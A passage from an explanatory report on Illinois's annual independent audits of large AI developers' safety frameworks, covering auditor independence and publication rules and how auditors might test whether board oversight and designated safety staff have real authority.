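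From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they have substantially complied with the state's law. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but can't have a financial interest in the company or be paid according to the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

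The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that these audits check companies against their own standards. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that promised a lot. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, includes a section on who is responsible for risk. That section is a useful guide, but a company could easily copy it without intending to follow it.

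The Illinois audit could examine more than paperwork, because auditors must assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff who carry out the framework. This requirement is a stronger version of the idea New York abandoned. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to check whether these people have real authority and resources, and lists oversight by the board or a committee among the controls a developer might show auditors. The firm also warns that few auditors will qualify at first, because financial auditors tend to know little about AI safety and AI researchers have seldom done formal audits.

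An auditor can easily confirm that a committee met and that someone presented slides. To find out whether directors challenged anything, the auditor would have to look for evidence that decisions changed, such as staff repeating a test because a director doubted the result. Kolter's testimony that his committee twice formally requested a delay is evidence of this kind, and auditors could ask every developer's board for similar examples.
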